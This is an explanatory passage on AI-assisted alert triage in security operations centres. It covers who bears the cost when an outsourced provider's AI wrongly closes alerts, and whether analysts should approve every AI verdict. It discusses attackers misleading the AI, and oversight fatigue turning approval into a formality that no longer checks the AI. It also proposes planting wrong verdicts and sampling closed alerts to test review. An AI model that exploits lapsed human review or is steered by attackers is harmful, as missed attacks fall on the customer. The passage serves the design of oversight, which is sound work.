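When an organization hires an outside SOC, the provider pays for reviews, but the customer suffers most of the loss from a missed attack. In the example, the provider saves $15 each time its AI closes an alert, while the customer carries the $500,000 risk. A provider that considered only its own costs would therefore close too many alerts. Customers can reduce this conflict of interest by writing into the contract which alerts the AI may close, how many closures people will review and who pays for a miss. The same applies to AI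 vendors, and ASD's ACSC suggests asking them who is accountable when the AI makes an error.

Setting the limit is therefore partly a negotiation about who bears which risk. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. A SOC can calculate a limit from any cost it chooses, but someone with authority over the business has to accept the $500,000 figure.

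### Whether a person should make every decision

Requiring a person to approve every verdict has advantages. Analysts have local knowledge that the AI lacks, and they can notice when an attacker has misled it. Their mistakes also vary from person to person, while an AI system may repeat the same mistake on every similar alert. Most of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rejected language models for core security decisions. Even imperfect review can help. In the phishing trial, reviewers caught about half of the attacks that the AI had wrongly cleared.

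But approval can become a formality when almost every verdict is right. If an AI system meets the limit of 3 in 100,000, an analyst who approves 50 of its dismissals a day will see a wrong one about once every 667 working days, or nearly three years. Few people could stay attentive for that long. An analyst who has stopped reading would produce almost the same records as one who checks everything carefully, so the organisation might not realise that approval was no longer a safeguard. ASD's ACSC lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI, alongside over-reliance.

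A SOC can test whether its analysts check verdicts before approving them by planting some wrong ones, as Bono did, and counting how many of those the analysts reject. If they catch few, the SOC should change the work, because telling analysts to be more careful will not make attacks more common.

There is a strong case for requiring human approval of containment that could stop a business or destroy evidence, because these decisions are few and each deserves a person's full attention. For routine dismissals, analysts would probably do more good by reviewing a sample thoroughly than by approving every one. Approving all 13,764 daily alerts at the Illinois centre would take about 76 hours, even at 20 seconds each. In the same time, analysts could investigate about 306 randomly chosen closed alerts for 15 minutes each, without seeing the AI's verdict. In ten days they would review about 3,000,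 enough to test whether fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed alerts came from attacks. Most closed alerts would still go unread, so the centre would be accepting some missed attacks in return for a rough estimate of how many there were.
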